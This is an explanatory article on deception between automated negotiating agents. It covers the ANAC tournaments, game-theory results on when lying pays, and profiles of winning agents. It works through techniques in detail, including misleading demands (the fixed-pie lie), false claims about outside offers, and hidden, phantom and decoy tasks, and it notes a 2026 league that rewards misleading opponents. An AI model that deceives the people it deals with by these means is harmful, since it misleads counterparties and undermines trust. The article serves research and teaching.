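# What Automated Negotiation Competitions Teach About Deception Between AI Agents

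## How negotiating agents bargain and what counts as deceiving one another

In automated negotiation, computer programs called agents bargain with one another, or with people, on somebody's behalf. An agent might haggle over the price and delivery date of a shipment, or over how to divide a shared stock of resources. It starts with full information about what its own side wants and almost none about what the other side wants. Since 2010, researchers have compared such agents in a yearly tournament, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which has had seventeen editions.

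Because each side has to guess the other's preferences, each has a reason to hide its own and sometimes to fake them. Whether faking helps an agent depends at least as much on the rules as on the agents. The question has also become practical because language models, which can talk as well as bid, have begun to bargain too.

### Three items and two agents

Suppose agents A and B must divide three indivisible items, X, Y and Z. Each agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible deal a number. A values X at 5, Y at 3 and Z at 2, while B values them at 2, 3 and 5. An agent's utility from a deal is the sum of its values for the items it gets. This is a simple case of what *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) describes as a linear additive utility function. Most ANAC tournaments have used functions of this type. Each agent also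 has a reservation value of 4, the utility it gets if they reach no deal. Neither agent knows the other's utility function or reservation value.

There are eight ways to hand out the items:

| A takes | B takes | Utility to A | Utility to B | Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | nothing | 10 | 0 | yes |
| X, Y | Z | 8 | 5 | yes |
| X, Z | Y | 7 | 3 | no |
| Y, Z | X | 5 | 2 | no |
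| X | Y, Z | 5 | 8 | yes |
| Y | X, Z | 3 | 7 | no |
| Z | X, Y | 2 | 5 | no |
| nothing | X, Y, Z | 0 | 10 | yes |

A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other. The split that gives X and Z to A and Y to B, worth 7 to A and 3 to B, is not efficient, because swapping Z for Y would raise those values to 8 and 5. In two of the four efficient deals, one agent takes everything and the other gets 0, which no agent with a reservation value of 4 would accept.

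That leaves two deals, one worth 8 to A and 5 to B, the other worth 5 to A and 8 to B. A gets X and B gets Z in both, so the agents are contesting only Y, which they value equally. Fairness doesn't settle who should get it, because the two deals have the same total (13) and the same product (40), and the Nash solution, a standard benchmark of fairness, maximises the product. ANAC's recent leagues score an agent by its advantage, which is the utility of the deal minus the reservation value, divided by the most the agent could have gained. A scores 4/6, or 0.67, with Y and 1/6, or 0.17, without it, a difference of half the scale.

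### Taking turns until the deadline

Most of the tournaments use the alternating offers protocol, which *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) defines formally. In the three-item case, A opens by asking for all three items. There is nothing to accept yet, so A's only other choice on this turn is to leave. B can now accept, make a counteroffer or walk away. B asks for all three items in return, which cancels A's offer because an agent can accept only the most recent proposal. A then asks for only X and Y, leaving Z for B, and B demands Y and Z. Both can repeat these demands until the deadline, and if it passes without an acceptance, each gets 4.

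Suppose A has the last turn, and B is demanding Y and Z. A gets 5 if it accepts and 4 if it refuses, so it should accept. B would be in the same position if it had the last turn and A were demanding X and Y. A known deadline therefore favours whoever makes the last offer, as long as that offer gives the other side slightly more than its reservation value. The agent making the offer can only guess that value.

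A deadline can be set in rounds or in clock time. Under the 2026 rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), both agents know in advance how many rounds they have. In 2015, agents negotiated in groups of three with a limit of three minutes of clock time, and an offer became a deal only once both of the other agents had accepted it in turn.

### What is inside an agent

A typical agent has a bidding strategy, which decides what to ask for; an opponent model, which estimates what the other side wants or how it will behave; and an acceptance rule. The sample agent in ANAC's *ANL 2026 League Tutorial* has exactly these three parts, as do most serious entries. One such entry is ChargingBoul, which its author has described in full and which missed first place in the 2022 tournament by 0.001 points of average utility.

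As Shymanski (2025), in *ChargingBoul*, explains, the agent's bids follow a target that falls over time:

g(t) = m + (1 − m)(1 − t^(1/E))

Here t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, m is the target's minimum (0.5 by default, on a scale where the best possible deal is worth 1), and E sets how late the target falls. With the default E of 0.1, the target is still above 0.99 at half time. It is about 0.83 when a tenth of the time remains, and then drops quickly to 0.5. Negotiation researchers call conceding almost nothing until shortly before the deadline a Boulware strategy. In the three-item case, an agent on this curve would ask for everything for about nine tenths of the session, then for X and Y, and would settle for X alone only at the end.

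To decide whether to accept an offer, ChargingBoul works out its own next bid and accepts if the offer is better than that bid. ANAC's sample agent does the same.

ChargingBoul uses one model to estimate an opponent's preferences and another to estimate its strategy. The strategy model looks at the offers from the previous session with the same opponent. It splits them into an earlier and a later half, checks whether the later half contains more distinct offers, and if so repeats the check on that half. If the check succeeds five or more times, the opponent was saving its new offers for the end, and ChargingBoul classifies it as Boulware. A similar count, using the average utility of the offers, separates the remaining opponents into conceders, which steadily lower their demands, and hardliners, which barely lower theirs. Near the deadline, ChargingBoul makes extra concessions to Boulware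 opponents but not to hardliners. Shymanski reasons that hardliners depend on opponents giving in, so over a whole tournament a failed deal hurts them more than it hurts ChargingBoul.

### How demands inform a model, and mislead it

Two negotiators who told each other their priorities could often find a better deal for both, but they mostly don't, because they fear the other side will exploit what it learns. An agent therefore has to derive this information from the offers, according to *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015). Automated agents have plenty of offers to learn from, since two programs can exchange thousands of bids in under a minute, while two people may exchange as few as ten in a negotiation.

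The simplest preference model, which is still common, estimates how important each item is to an opponent by counting how often the opponent asks for it. Suppose B bargains straightforwardly and its first four offers ask for X, Y and Z; then Y and Z; then Y and Z again; then X and Z. B has asked for Z four times, Y three times and X twice, so the model ranks Z above Y above X. Scaled to add up to 10, the estimates are 4.4, 3.3 and 2.2, against true values of 5, 3 and 2. This is a good result from four offers, but it depends entirely on the assumption that B asks most often for what it values most.

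B could instead ask for X, Y and Z, then X and Y twice, then X and Z. This reverses the counts, so the model ranks X first and Z last, and B appears to have nearly the same priorities as A. B then "gives up" X and asks for Y and Z in exchange.

If A relies on its model, the deal it should hold out for, X and Y for itself and Z for B, seems to leave B with only 2.2, too little for B to accept. The proposed deal seems to be a nearly even split, with 5 for A and 5.6 for B. In fact B gets 8, and it gave up an item it hardly wanted in exchange for Y. People who study human bargaining call this move the fixed-pie lie. In 2026, when the league began to reward agents for misleading their opponents' models, ANAC's call for entries illustrated the move with a fruit basket. Anna likes bananas least but acts as if she likes them best, then lets Bart have them in return for everything else.

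The trick works only if B knows or guesses that A wants X most (in the fruit basket example, Anna knows Bart's taste beforehand). B must also choose its false demands carefully, because A can accept them. The four demands above are safe because each leaves A with at most 3, which is below A's reservation value. But if B had asked for X alone, A could have taken Y and Z for 5 and left B with 2, which is worse for B than no deal. A might even propose that split itself to accommodate B.

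A's decisions must also depend on its model of B. An agent that bids by the clock and accepts whatever beats its own next bid will behave the same way whatever it infers about B. ChargingBoul uses its estimate of the other side's preferences in only one situation. Near the deadline, against a Boulware opponent, it goes back to the best offer it has received if it estimates the opponent's utility from that offer to be below 0.6. An opponent whose demands had made its own gains look small would meet that condition more easily.

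### Where deception begins

In this setting, deception means deliberately misrepresenting one's preferences, limits or goods, in words or actions, so that the other side forms a false belief about them. Much of what looks sly in a negotiation does not meet this definition. For six kinds of conduct, the table shows what B might do to get Y and what the rules must permit for B to do it.

| Conduct | What B does | What the rules must permit |
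|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | Asks for Y and Z until the last turn | Offers |
| Concealment | Varies its demands so that they reveal little | Offers |
| Misrepresentation by offers | Keeps asking for X in order to give it up later | Offers |
| False statement about preferences | Tells A that X matters most to it | Text, or a step in which agents declare preferences |
| False claim about an outside option | Tells A that it can get 6 elsewhere, when it can get 4 | Text or other assertions |
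| Broken promise | Gets Y now by promising A the best item next time, and then keeps that too | A way to promise, and a later deal or delivery |

Tough bargaining and concealment alone are not deception. An observer can find it hard to tell tough bargaining from misrepresentation by offers, since both consist only of demands. One workable test is whether the agent would make the same demands of an opponent that did not model its preferences. An agent that holds out for Y and Z would, because it values them. An agent that asks for X and Y, worth 5 to it, when it could have asked for Y and Z, worth 8, has no good reason to do so except to mislead its opponent.

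Concealment leaves the other side's model uninformed, whereas misrepresentation makes it wrong. ChargingBoul picks its bids at random from a band around its target, partly to explore the possible deals and partly, Shymanski writes, to make its strategy harder to detect. This is concealment, because nothing in it suggests that the agent likes something it doesn't.

Deception is harder to identify when it concerns an agent's limits than when it concerns its preferences. If B repeatedly refuses 5, A may well conclude that B has an alternative worth more than 4. But B hasn't claimed this, and would have refused just as firmly if A had concluded nothing, so this is still tough bargaining. Falsely saying "I have an offer of 6 from someone else" is deception. If A believes it, A must rule out the deal that gives B 5, and the only efficient deal left that both could accept is the one that gives B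 8. A single false statement can therefore have the same effect as a series of misleading demands, without the risk that A will accept a demand B didn't want accepted.

An agent cannot send such a sentence under the alternating offers protocol. This is a form of what Vente and colleagues call proposal-based negotiation, in which an agent can only accept, make a counterproposal or end the talks. An offer is not a statement, so an agent that can send only offers cannot state a falsehood. When B asks for X and Y, it commits to taking them if A agrees, and that commitment holds however little B wants X. Tournaments of this type can therefore show whether misleading demands help an agent, but not whether lying in words does.

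When a protocol requires agents to disclose more information, they have more ways to falsify it. Under the monotonic concession protocol, a variant of which appears in the survey by Baarslag and colleagues, agents must first disclose something about their order of preference, and each later offer must be worth less to the agent making it than the one before. Suppose B declares A's values as its own, then asks in turn for all three items, for X and Y, for X and Z, and for Y and Z. By the declared values, B is conceding steadily, from 10 to 8 to 7 to 5. By its real values, the offers are worth 10, 5, 7 and 8, so after the first step B is asking for more each time, and nobody can detect this without seeing its utility function.

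Argumentation-based protocols also let agents send assertions and arguments along with their proposals, and free text does the same with fewer restrictions. Both allow agents to make promises and to lie about their preferences or outside options. As Vente and colleagues note, the receiving agent must decide whether to accept an assertion, and what follows if it does. It doesn't face these decisions when there are only offers. A promise can be broken only if something happens after the agreement. In a one-off division of three items, nothing does, because the deal takes effect as agreed.

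### The competition

Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University organised the first ANAC in 2010, with seven teams; by 2015 there were 24. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015) says the competition aims to encourage agents that negotiate well in varied circumstances, to compare strategies objectively, and to build a research community with shared agents and test scenarios. The organisers change the task nearly every year, and the competition has split into leagues that differ in what agents may say and do. In the Automated Negotiation League, the direct descendant of the original contest, agents exchange only offers. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* (Baarslag, 2026) dates the Supply Chain Management League to 2019. In that league, each agent bargains for the manager of a simulated factory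 and tries to maximise the factory's profit. In the Human-Agent Negotiation league, agents negotiate against people, with free text as well as offers. There have also been leagues for the board game Diplomacy and the party game Werewolf. For 2027, ANAC plans a league in which an agent and a person team up against a third party.

The tournaments have run on three platforms. Genius, a Java program that simulates single negotiations and whole tournaments, was used from 2010 to 2019, its successor GeniusWeb from 2020 to 2023, and the Python library NegMAS since then. The record is unusually useful because the organisers publish the agents. Entrants to the Automated Negotiation League must submit their source code, which is then added to a public package. NegMAS's documentation page *ANAC Competition* explains how to obtain agents from almost every earlier year. Some are Python versions that an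 AI system translated from the Java, and these may not behave exactly like the originals. Researchers can run a new agent against the winners of ten years ago. They can also read an old agent's code to find out whether its demands served to mislead or only to get the terms it sought, which is often unclear from its offers alone.

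## What theory says about when a protocol rewards misrepresentation

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin published *Rules of Encounter* in 1994, sixteen years before the first ANAC. The book is about how to choose negotiation rules under which nobody gains by building an agent that lies. It later won the Influential Paper Award from IFAAMAS, an international foundation for research on systems of several AI agents, which noted that much of the earlier research on such systems had assumed that the agents share a goal (IFAAMAS, 2026). Rosenschein and Zlotkin instead assumed selfish agents and used game theory, which economists had already used to study the same problem for a buyer and a seller.

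### Postmen with hidden letters

The book's simplest setting is the task-oriented domain. Each agent starts with a set of tasks that it could do alone, and a cost function gives the cost of doing any set of tasks. A deal reassigns the tasks. An agent's utility is the cost of its original tasks minus the cost of the tasks it ends up with, so it gets 0 without a deal. The agents declare their tasks and then choose the deal with the highest product of utilities, which is the Nash solution again. If several deals tie, they choose the one with the highest total utility, and they choose at random if a tie remains.

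Rosenschein and Zlotkin, in *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, illustrate the problem with two postmen, Agent 1 and Agent 2, who must deliver their letters and return to the post office. Each cares only about how far he walks. The road is a loop 8 units long. Agent 1 has a letter for address b, 1 unit from the post office in one direction, and another for address f, 3 units away in the other direction. Agent 2 has a letter for address e, on the far side of the loop. Each would walk 8 units alone. If both declare their letters honestly, they toss a coin to decide who walks the loop with all the letters, so each expects to walk 4 units.

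If agent 1 hides its letter for b, it appears to need only 6 units of walking, to f and back, so agent 2 can't expect agent 1 to accept a deal in which agent 1 walks 8. The only deal left gives both declared letters to agent 2, which walks 8, as it would have done alone. Agent 1 then secretly delivers the hidden letter, walking 2 units to b and back.

This lie works because there are so few ways to divide the letters that a small change in the declared costs turns a coin toss into a certainty. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's remedy is the all-or-nothing deal, a lottery in which one agent does everything and the declared costs set the odds. When agent 1 hides letter b, the agents declare costs of 6 and 8, and the joint trip costs 8. Cooperation seems to save 6, or 3 each, so agent 1 must make the trip with probability 3/8 (6 − 8 × 3/8 = 3). But when agent 2 makes the trip, agent 1 still has to deliver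 the hidden letter, at a cost of 2. Agent 1's expected cost is therefore 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25, compared with 4 if it had been honest.

An agent can also invent tasks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, distinguish phantoms, which the agent could not produce if asked, from decoys, which it could. In one of their examples, both agents have letters for the same two addresses on separate roads, and each would rather visit the nearer one. Honest agents toss a coin and save 3 on average. If agent 1 invents a letter for an address far beyond the nearer one, agent 2 won't take that road, so agent 1 gets it and saves 4 for certain. A lottery in which one agent delivers everything removes this gain too. Agent 1 would have to make the trip with probability 3/4, and whenever the trip fell to agent 2, agent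 2 would ask for the nonexistent letter.

An agent can still gain from a decoy under the lottery, because it can write the invented letter if it has to produce it. Suppose agent 1's own round costs 6, agent 2's costs 4 and the joint round costs 7, so that honest agents save 1.5 each. Agent 1 declares an extra letter that adds nothing to the cost of its own round but adds 2 to the joint round. The apparent saving shrinks to 0.5 each. But agent 1 leaves out the invented letter when it draws the trip, so its real saving averages 1.72. Agent 1 gains 0.22 by lying, while agent 2 loses 1. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that in domains of this kind, an agent which knows only that its own tasks cost more than the other's can construct a decoy that may help it and will never hurt it.

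Their main result sorts the profitable lies by the type of domain and the type of deal.

| Type of domain | Agents divide the tasks outright | Agents draw lots for the whole load | Agents may draw lots over any division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive: combining two sets of tasks never adds cost (postmen on any map) | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Decoy | Hidden, decoy |
| Concave: extra tasks never cost more for an agent that already has more to do (database queries) | Hidden, phantom, decoy | None | Hidden |
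| Modular: combining tasks saves only the cost of those that overlap (faxes, with a charge per connection) | Hidden | None | Hidden |

In subadditive domains, the two lottery columns omit phantoms only on the assumption that a liar faces a heavy enough penalty when the other agent asks for the missing task. The concave row has fewer entries because a good decoy must take little work for the liar but a lot for whoever makes the joint trip, which is impossible in a concave domain.

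An entry in the table means that lying can beat honesty in some encounter with an honest agent that takes declarations at face value. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that an agent can also lie without declaring anything, by bargaining as if the false tasks were real. This is the only way to lie under a protocol that carries only offers. Most ANAC negotiations resemble what Rosenschein and Zlotkin call worth-oriented domains, in which agents rate every outcome on a scale. They found lying harder to prevent in these domains.

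### Bidding below one's value

An agent haggling over a price must choose whether to misstate its limit and by how much. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses this choice in a sealed-bid double auction with one buyer and one seller. The item is worth v to the buyer and c to the seller. Each knows its own figure and, in the standard example, knows only that the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They submit prices at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise, they don't trade.

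Suppose the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4. Its asks then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, with a density of 3/2. If the buyer raises a bid of b by a tiny amount ε, it wins extra trades with probability 3ε/2, and each is worth v − b to it. It also pays ε/2 more in every trade it would have made anyway, and the probability of such a trade is 3/2 × (b − 1/4). The best bid balances the two effects:

v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

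The same reasoning from the seller's side leads back to an ask of 2c/3 + 1/4. Each strategy is the best reply to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. (For a buyer with v below 1/4 the formula gives a bid above v, but this does no harm, because no seller asks that little.)

A buyer with a value of 0.8 therefore bids about 0.62. If the seller has a cost of 0.4 and asks about 0.52, they trade at 0.57. If the seller has a cost of 0.6 and asks 0.65, they don't trade, although a trade would have produced a joint gain of 0.2. They trade only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. Their expected joint gain is 9/64, or 0.141, whereas two honest bidders would share 1/6, or 0.167. Shading their prices therefore reduces their expected joint gain by about 16%, and each side bears half of the loss.

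Neither the buyer nor the seller can fix this by being honest alone. If the seller is honest, the buyer does best by bidding 2v/3 rather than v, which raises the buyer's expected gain from 0.083 to 0.111 and cuts the seller's from 0.083 to 0.037.

Shading is not deception, because a seller who knows the equilibrium can work out from a bid of 0.62 that the buyer's value is 0.8, and nobody forms a false belief. Deals still fail because each side has already committed to a price. A tournament may therefore have many failed negotiations and no deception.

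### What truthful rules can achieve

Rules under which honesty is the best strategy are easy to design. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, the game can be replaced with a mediator who asks both sides privately for their values, works out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carries out the result. Lying to the mediator would be the same as playing a different strategy in the original game, where each side's equilibrium strategy was already its best response to the other side's strategy. Game theorists call this argument the revelation principle, and they call a protocol incentive compatible if honest reporting is an equilibrium under it.

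The principle does not guarantee that truthful traders will make every beneficial trade. For the double auction, the mediator would order a trade whenever v exceeds c by at least 1/4, at a price of (v + c + 0.5)/3. A buyer with a value of 0.8 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 would both tell the truth and still leave without a deal, because the mediator applies the same shading they would otherwise have applied themselves.

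Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, used the principle to find out whether any other rules could do better. Since every equilibrium has an honest equivalent, they needed to search only the honest protocols. They assumed one buyer, one seller and one indivisible object. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within a known range, and the ranges overlap. Both sides are neutral towards risk and value money in the same way whether or not they own the object. Under these assumptions, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no protocol can have all four of the following properties:

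- Honest reporting is an equilibrium.
- Participation is voluntary, in that neither side expects to lose by taking part once it knows its own value.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The obstacle to removing the incentive to lie is that doing so can cost money. In an example from Rosenschein and Zlotkin's lecture, telephone companies bid by computer to carry a call. The lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest price, so with bids of 18, 20 and 23 cents the winner gets 20. No company gains by misstating its cost, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it receives if it does. The caller pays 2 cents more than the lowest bid.

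The equivalent for a single buyer and seller would charge the buyer the seller's reported cost, c, and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, v. Each side's report would then affect only whether they trade, so neither would have a reason to lie. But someone would have to cover the difference between v and c, and a two-party negotiation has no outside party to do so. With v and c uniform between 0 and 1, the subsidy averages 1/6, equal to the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

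They also proved that, for these uniform values, no voluntary, unsubsidised rules can produce a higher total gain than the equilibrium of the double auction. If both sides play an equilibrium, extra rounds, messages or more elaborate procedures therefore cannot raise the total above 84% of the potential gains from trade.

A designer can still get honest bargaining by accepting fewer trades. If the rules fix the price at 0.5 and let each side say yes or no, neither has any reason to lie, and together they gain 1/8 on average, which is 75% of the possible gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that the loss is at most half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

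Relaxing the assumptions can also reduce or eliminate the efficiency loss. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 is fully efficient and gives neither side a reason to lie. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) showed that efficient trade is possible when an agent's wealth affects how much it wants the object, provided that its private information doesn't affect its utility too strongly. The loss also shrinks towards zero in markets with many buyers and sellers, a finding they credit to a series of papers since 1985.

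The theorem doesn't strictly cover most ANAC negotiations, where agents divide several items or settle several issues without a separate money payment. Economists are still extending the analysis beyond the original case. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study two agents and two assets, which they regard as a minimal departure from that case, and already need three numbers to describe each agent's preferences. For the tournaments, the theorem is best read as a warning that missed deals are a normal consequence of private information, even between capable agents.

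### When words carry information

In all of these protocols a message has a direct effect. A bid can become a price, and a declared letter changes the division of work. Free text has no such effect, and economists call it cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, to explain when a listener should believe what a speaker says. If an able person would be bored in the easy job and a less able person would be miserable in the hard one, Sally has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she would want the hard job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing when she says she is able, because she would say so either way.

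Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model covers the intermediate case, where the speaker wants to seem slightly better than she is. Precise claims are then not credible, since the employer would discount them and Sally would inflate them further to compensate. Vague claims can still be credible because, if the employer distinguishes only a few broad levels of ability, claiming the next level up may put Sally in a job she can't handle. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer her claims have to be.

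In the three-item negotiation, B wants A to believe that B has an outside offer, whatever B's real alternative is. B's false claim of an offer is therefore like the claim of an applicant who wants the hard job regardless. If A is rational, it ignores the claim, so B gains from lying only if A is more trusting than it should be.

Statements about priorities are harder to classify, since honest ones can help both sides but an agent may gain more from a fixed-pie lie.

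Farrell and Gibbons (1988), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, argued that talk can also matter when buyer and seller disagree only about price, because a negotiator cares about the chance of a deal as well as its terms. Admitting that one is keen to trade invites a worse price but makes the other side more willing to keep negotiating. Only someone with a lot to gain will accept that trade-off, so the admission is believable.

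*On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) found this pattern in millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower than other items, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. The paper concludes that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will take less in order to sell sooner. A patient seller has no reason to imitate them, because doing so would attract lower offers in return for a faster sale that the seller doesn't need.

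Theory alone cannot settle whether agents will use talk in this way, because there is always an equilibrium in which listeners ignore everything and speakers, knowing this, babble. Farrell and Rabin consider that implausible between people who share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. They also cite a 1995 experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman in which people who could talk while bargaining achieved more than Myerson and Satterthwaite's upper limit, which applies only to negotiators who lie whenever they would gain from it. Their explanation is that some people tell the truth even when they would gain from lying.

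### Predictions for the tournaments

The leagues differ in several of the features these results depend on, so their records can be used to test them. Where agents exchange only offers, holding out should be common and should prevent some deals. Misleading demands should help an agent only against opponents that act on a model of it, and should work best when, like decoys, they are something the agent could make good on if it had to.

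Agents should gain less from misstating their limits in leagues where each has many possible trading partners, because a partner who is offered an unreasonable price can go elsewhere. Lies that a later delivery would expose should become rarer when the rules punish them, but lies that the agent can make true if it has to should persist. Where agents can write free-form messages, false claims about outside offers should have no effect on a rational opponent. If such claims do help an agent in a tournament, the result shows how credulous the other entrants were.

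These predictions come from equilibrium theory, whose assumptions are hard for a program to meet. Chatterjee and Samuelson's bidders know the range and likelihood of each other's values, and each assumes that the other has found its best strategy. ANAC entrants usually know neither the other side's utility function nor its program. Zlotkin and Rosenschein argued that programs fit game theory better than people in some ways, because a program follows a fixed strategy and can have an explicit utility function. But they accepted that programs can't reason without limit, and Vente and colleagues also cite limited computing resources as a reason not to assume perfect rationality.

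Zlotkin and Rosenschein also imagined designers who meet beforehand, agree on a protocol and adopt a recommended strategy that none of them gains by abandoning. Tournament entrants write their agents separately and try to beat one another, so the best strategy depends on who else has entered. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.8 should bid 0.62 against a seller who shades in equilibrium, but only 0.53 against an honest one. Researchers have therefore turned to empirical game theory, in which they simulate what happens when agents can switch to whichever strategy has been doing well.

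The gap is widest for deception in the strict sense. In equilibrium, each side allows for the other's incentive to mislead, so lies do not produce systematically false beliefs. How much an agent can gain by deceiving real opponents depends on how naively they interpret its offers and messages, which only experiments and tournaments can measure.

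## Tournaments in which agents exchange only offers, 2010 to 2025

From 2010 to 2025, agents in ANAC's main league could send one another only offers. The results confirm the prediction that such agents would hold out for better terms and lose some deals by doing so. The results provide much less evidence about misleading demands, because the winners whose workings are public did not depend on such demands.

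### How the rules changed

The organisers added a new complication in most years. Baarslag and colleagues trace the changes up to 2015, and *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) continues the history to 2022.

| Edition | What was new | What it meant for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Two agents, additive utility functions, a deadline | Delay cost nothing until time ran out |
| 2011 | Deals lost value over time in some scenarios | Holding out could be expensive |
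| 2012 | Reservation values | Walking away could beat a poor deal |
| 2013 | Agents could store data between sessions, but opponents were anonymous | It could learn about the field, but not about a particular rival |
| 2014 | Nonlinear utility functions and about 10³⁰ possible deals | It could not list every deal, let alone rank them |
| 2015–2018 | Three agents, all of whom had to agree | One stubborn agent could block the other two |
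| 2019–2020 | Two agents again, each with partial knowledge of its own utility function | It had to estimate what its own side wanted |
| 2021–2022 | Stored data again, with named opponents | It could adapt to each rival |
| 2024 | The other side's utility function was known | Only reservation values remained private |
| 2025 | One agent made several deals in sequence | The value of a deal depended on the others |

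Some of these changes affected what an opponent could learn from offers. When utilities are additive, an agent can estimate the worth of each item separately. Under the nonlinear functions of 2014, an item's worth depended on what came with it, so counting an opponent's past demands revealed less about its preferences. In 2019 and 2020, the organisers gave agents incomplete utility functions to imitate the position of a program that has to estimate a person's wishes. An agent in that position may make misleading demands by mistake, which isn't deception.

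The first winner, Agent K from Nagoya Institute of Technology, estimated the best offer it could expect later, E, from the average and spread of the offers it had received. It set its target at 1 − (1 − E)t^α, where t again runs from 0 to 1 and α controls the speed of concession. If E stayed at 0.7, the target fell from 1 at the start to 0.7 at the deadline. Agent K then proposed a random deal above the target. Opponents that offered little lowered its forecast and therefore its demands, which gave designers of later agents a reason to make them offer little.

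### HardHeaded and Gahboninho, 2011

Eighteen teams entered the 2011 competition, which *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes in detail. The qualifying round took 16,524 negotiations and left eight finalists. HardHeaded, written by a team at Delft University of Technology, won the final with an average utility of 0.749, followed by Gahboninho from Bar-Ilan University with 0.740 and IAMhaggler2011 from the University of Southampton with 0.686. These figures come from 30 repetitions of the final, which the organisers ran afterwards to reduce the effect of chance.

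HardHeaded chose each offer in three steps. First, it used a curve, which its designers had tuned on sample scenarios, to set the range of utility to demand at that moment. The curve stayed high for most of the session, but if the scenario discounted late deals, HardHeaded began conceding faster at a point that depended on the discount. Second, it counted how often each option had appeared in the opponent's offers. Third, from the deals within its current range, which were all about equally good for itself, it proposed the one the opponent seemed to like best.

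The organisers measured how far each finalist conceded by comparing the lowest utility it demanded, m, with the utility it would get from the opponent's favourite deal, f. The concession rate is (1 − m)/(1 − f), so an agent that never concedes scores 0 and one that offers the opponent's favourite deal scores 1. The organisers tested the finalists against a program that lowered its demands steadily and one that never lowered them.

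| Agent | Concession rate against a steady conceder | Concession rate against an opponent that never concedes | Average utility in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.749 |
| Gahboninho | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.740 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.686 |
| Agent K (entered again as AgentK2) | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.681 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.680 |

Against the steady conceder, the agents that conceded least did best, and differences in concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in utility among the finalists and some simple benchmark programs. Against the immovable opponent, agents that conceded more tended to do slightly better, but the relationship was weak.

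The new discounts worked against HardHeaded's approach in only four of the eight scenarios in the final. The teams had supplied the scenarios themselves, and the other four had no discount. Where there was one, a deal's utility at time t was its original utility multiplied by d^t. In the scenario with the steepest discount, d was 0.424, so a deal worth 0.9 at the start was worth 0.59 at half time and 0.38 at the deadline. The undiscounted scenarios included the two in which the agents' interests clashed most. Those two largely decided the ranking, because in the other six even the worst agent earned roughly 80% of what the best one did. HardHeaded and Gahboninho both did well in those two.

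HardHeaded simply held out, and its demands followed a curve fixed before the session. It used its model of the opponent only to make its offers more attractive.

Gahboninho is harder to classify. In its first few bids, it conceded slowly to a utility of 0.9 while watching whether the opponent adjusted to it. If the opponent was conceding or adapting, Gahboninho gave up almost nothing more. If the opponent was even more stubborn, Gahboninho gave way to avoid losing the deal. An opponent that learned from its behaviour would therefore have concluded that it didn't yield, although it did yield to opponents that refused to move. An agent that merely wanted good terms could behave the same way, but the organisers described Gahboninho as also trying to "assert selfishness". Of the leading agents whose workings are public, it came closest to misrepresenting its limits.

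### CUHKAgent, 2012

The results slides in the University of Southampton's *The Third Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (2012) show that the 2012 organisers tested discounts much more evenly. They took 24 basic scenarios and made three versions of each, with discount factors of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 and reservation values of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 in different combinations. The final had 46,080 negotiations. Discounting also applied to the reservation value. If the discount factor and reservation value were both 0.5, an agent that left at once got 0.5, while one that reached the deadline without a deal got 0.25.

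Seventeen teams entered. CUHKAgent, by Jianye Hao and Ho-fung Leung of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, won with a score of 0.626. AgentLG came second with 0.622, and OMACagent (0.618) and TheNegotiator Reloaded (0.617) shared third place.

CUHKAgent made four decisions on each turn:

1. It set the lowest utility it would currently accept. This threshold depended on the discount factor, on the number of possible deals and on how much the opponent was conceding.
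2. From the deals that met the threshold, it chose the one it estimated to be best for the opponent.
3. It accepted the opponent's latest offer if this beat either the threshold or the deal it was about to propose.
4. It treated its reservation value as if the opponent had offered it, and walked away if it would have accepted such an offer.

The last decision was CUHKAgent's response to the new rule. An agent that ignored its reservation value might hold out for a deal worth 0.6 at the deadline while that reservation value shrank. CUHKAgent compared the two throughout the negotiation. It had the highest average score of any finalist in the discounted scenarios and the second highest in the undiscounted ones.

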